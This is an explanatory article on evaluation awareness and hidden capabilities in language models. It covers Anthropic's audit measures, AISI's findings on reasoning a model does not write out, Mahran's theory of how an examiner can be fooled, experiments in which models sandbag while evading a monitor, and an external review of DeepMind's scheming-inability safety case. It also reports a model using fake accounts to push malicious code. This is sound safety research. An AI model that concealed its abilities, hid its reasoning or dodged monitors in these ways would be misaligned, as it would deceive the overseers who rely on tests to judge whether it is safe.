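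To find out whether suspicion affects a model's behaviour, a tester can vary the cues that make a situation look like a test, much as Déletang and colleagues varied the floor of the maze. Anthropic uses a related measure based on a model's internal activity. A LessWrong user, cheema (2026), reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the measure linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The 43% and AISI's 96% are compatible, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. cheema points out that Anthropic does not say whether recognition made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, which readers need to know to decide how far to trust the results.

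The same gap makes progress hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in recreations of the July incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or better at recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for settling such questions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only do this with problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could presumably recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI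 also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, but it has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

### What a system can hide from its examiner

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) analyses when an examiner can tell these apart. In its theory, the examiner and the system each have a partition, which divides the inputs into groups. Neither can distinguish between inputs in the same group of its own partition.

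In one example, a mathematics problem has four worked solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. A judge reads only the final answers, and so sorts the solutions into two groups. Three models take what Mahran calls the echo test, in which the judge sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to the judge. Model P can read both the reasoning and the answer but hides that it reads the reasoning. Models Q and R read only the answer, and R mistakes an 8 for a 3.

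| Solution sent | P replies | Q replies | R replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 |
| Flawed, 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 |
| Valid, 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 3 |
| Flawed, 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 3 |

The judge accepts everything from P and Q, and rejects R's last two replies. R cannot tell a valid solution ending in 3 from one ending in 8, so it must reply to both in the same way, and no single reply matches both. Passing the whole test therefore proves that a model distinguishes everything the judge does, but does not show whether it distinguishes more, as P does. The general result holds because a system must distinguish two inputs to reply to them differently, but may give both the same reply even when it distinguishes them.

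Suppose a better judge also reads the reasoning. If P cooperates, it can pass all four tests, which proves that it reads the reasoning. If it keeps giving the replies in the table, it fails on the two flawed solutions, as Q does. P and Q then behave identically on every input, so no judge who sees only their replies can tell them apart. We can conclude from a failure that a model cannot make a distinction only if we assume that it is doing its best.

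Testers who treat failure as a sign of concealment can do even worse. With the first judge, they would wrongly accuse R of concealment and wrongly clear P. The auditors who accused all three harmless models in the sandbagging game made a similar mistake. Mahran recommends including models that are genuinely weak when testing any method for detecting concealment.

The result depends on several assumptions:

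- The system's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, with no memory of earlier tests. Any random seed counts as part of the input.
- The examiner tries every input, or at least every one within the scope of the claim. Otherwise, a pass does not prove that the system draws all of the examiner's distinctions.
- The examiner grades by what the examiner can perceive, and at least one acceptable reply exists for every input.
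- To hide successfully, the system must know what it is imitating and be able to compute the right replies. The theorem proves that suitable replies exist, not that any real model would find them or want to.

If the examiner cannot control the random seed, a model like R might pass by luck. Suppose it answers 3 with probability a and 8 with probability at most 1 − a, whichever kind of test it receives. Its chance of passing one test of each kind is at most a(1 − a), which is never more than ¼. With five tests of each kind, the chance is at most (¼)^5, which is less than one in a thousand.

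The theorem concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which most tasks require but which does not guarantee success at them. For example, a program that copies back whatever it receives passes the echo test perfectly without understanding anything. The useful implication for safety is that a model that cannot notice flawed reasoning cannot do a task that requires noticing it. Tests of an uncooperative model cannot prove that it lacks this ability, so they cannot give an examiner this reason to consider it safe.

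Mahran's result is compatible with exhaustive testing of deterministic systems without memory, because if P's ability stayed hidden on every possible input, P would never use it. The hidden ability becomes dangerous if deployment includes inputs that the examiner did not try, if someone later trains the model further, or if the examiner cannot recognise a harmful reply, all of which are realistic for a language model.

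Real models have fallen short of perfect imitation. Mahran cites experiments by Li and colleagues (2025) in which researchers told models to underperform while another model monitored their reasoning and answers. When the models had no information about the monitor, it missed 2% to 6% of successful attempts. When they had that information and tried to avoid detection, it missed 16% to 36%, and most of the models also became worse at underperforming. A better examiner can catch such imperfect concealment. An additional monitor helps only if it detects a difference that the existing ones miss, so two copies of the same monitor are no better than one. Records that the model cannot alter, such as a log of its actions, are particularly valuable. Further training and noise added to the weights can expose even perfect concealment, because they change the model.

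### The case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument of the kind that Mahran's theory addresses, a safety case for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

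The case was that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the case, lacked at least one of these, as shown by its poor results on tasks designed to measure them. This approach does not require proof that the model's goals are good, since a model without the necessary abilities could not scheme successfully even if it tried.

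Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise DeepMind for arguing clearly and for publishing the argument and its tests. They judge that the results give moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on these particular tasks, but weak support to the claim that matters, that it would lack the relevant abilities in deployment.

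They found several gaps in the behavioural evidence. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests overlapped, so they provided less independent evidence than their number suggested. DeepMind did not make clear whether the case covered only the language model or also the tools, long-term memory and other software that employees might use with it. This matters because a model that fails a task alone may succeed with a search tool and a month of notes. DeepMind also did not prove that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

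Mahran's theorem implies that no set of behavioural tests could have provided that proof. The case could rule out deliberate underperformance only with other evidence, such as results after further training, an examination of the model's internals, or facts about how DeepMind trained it. DeepMind can still reasonably argue that inability is the more likely explanation, because a model needs some situational awareness to know that it should fail a test of situational awareness, and the model's predecessors showed little sign of it. This argument relies on knowledge of those earlier models as well as on the test results.

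The reviewers also dispute the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Ordinary human oversight missed both failures, even though no one was hiding anything. CrowdStrike is the better example because its estimated cost was at least $2 billion in the UK alone, while Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Neither event was a deliberate attack, but a scheming model might need to get only one such change past oversight.

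The review applies the standards of industries such as aviation, where a safety case supports a decision to operate. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used its case to decide on deployment or had intended it as exploratory research, for which those standards would be too strict. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft, but the review's main text reports no response to the criticisms. In the original paper, DeepMind acknowledged important weaknesses and maintained that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers reply that the case needs a clear expiry condition, because DeepMind can be expected to keep improving situational awareness, which also makes a model more useful.
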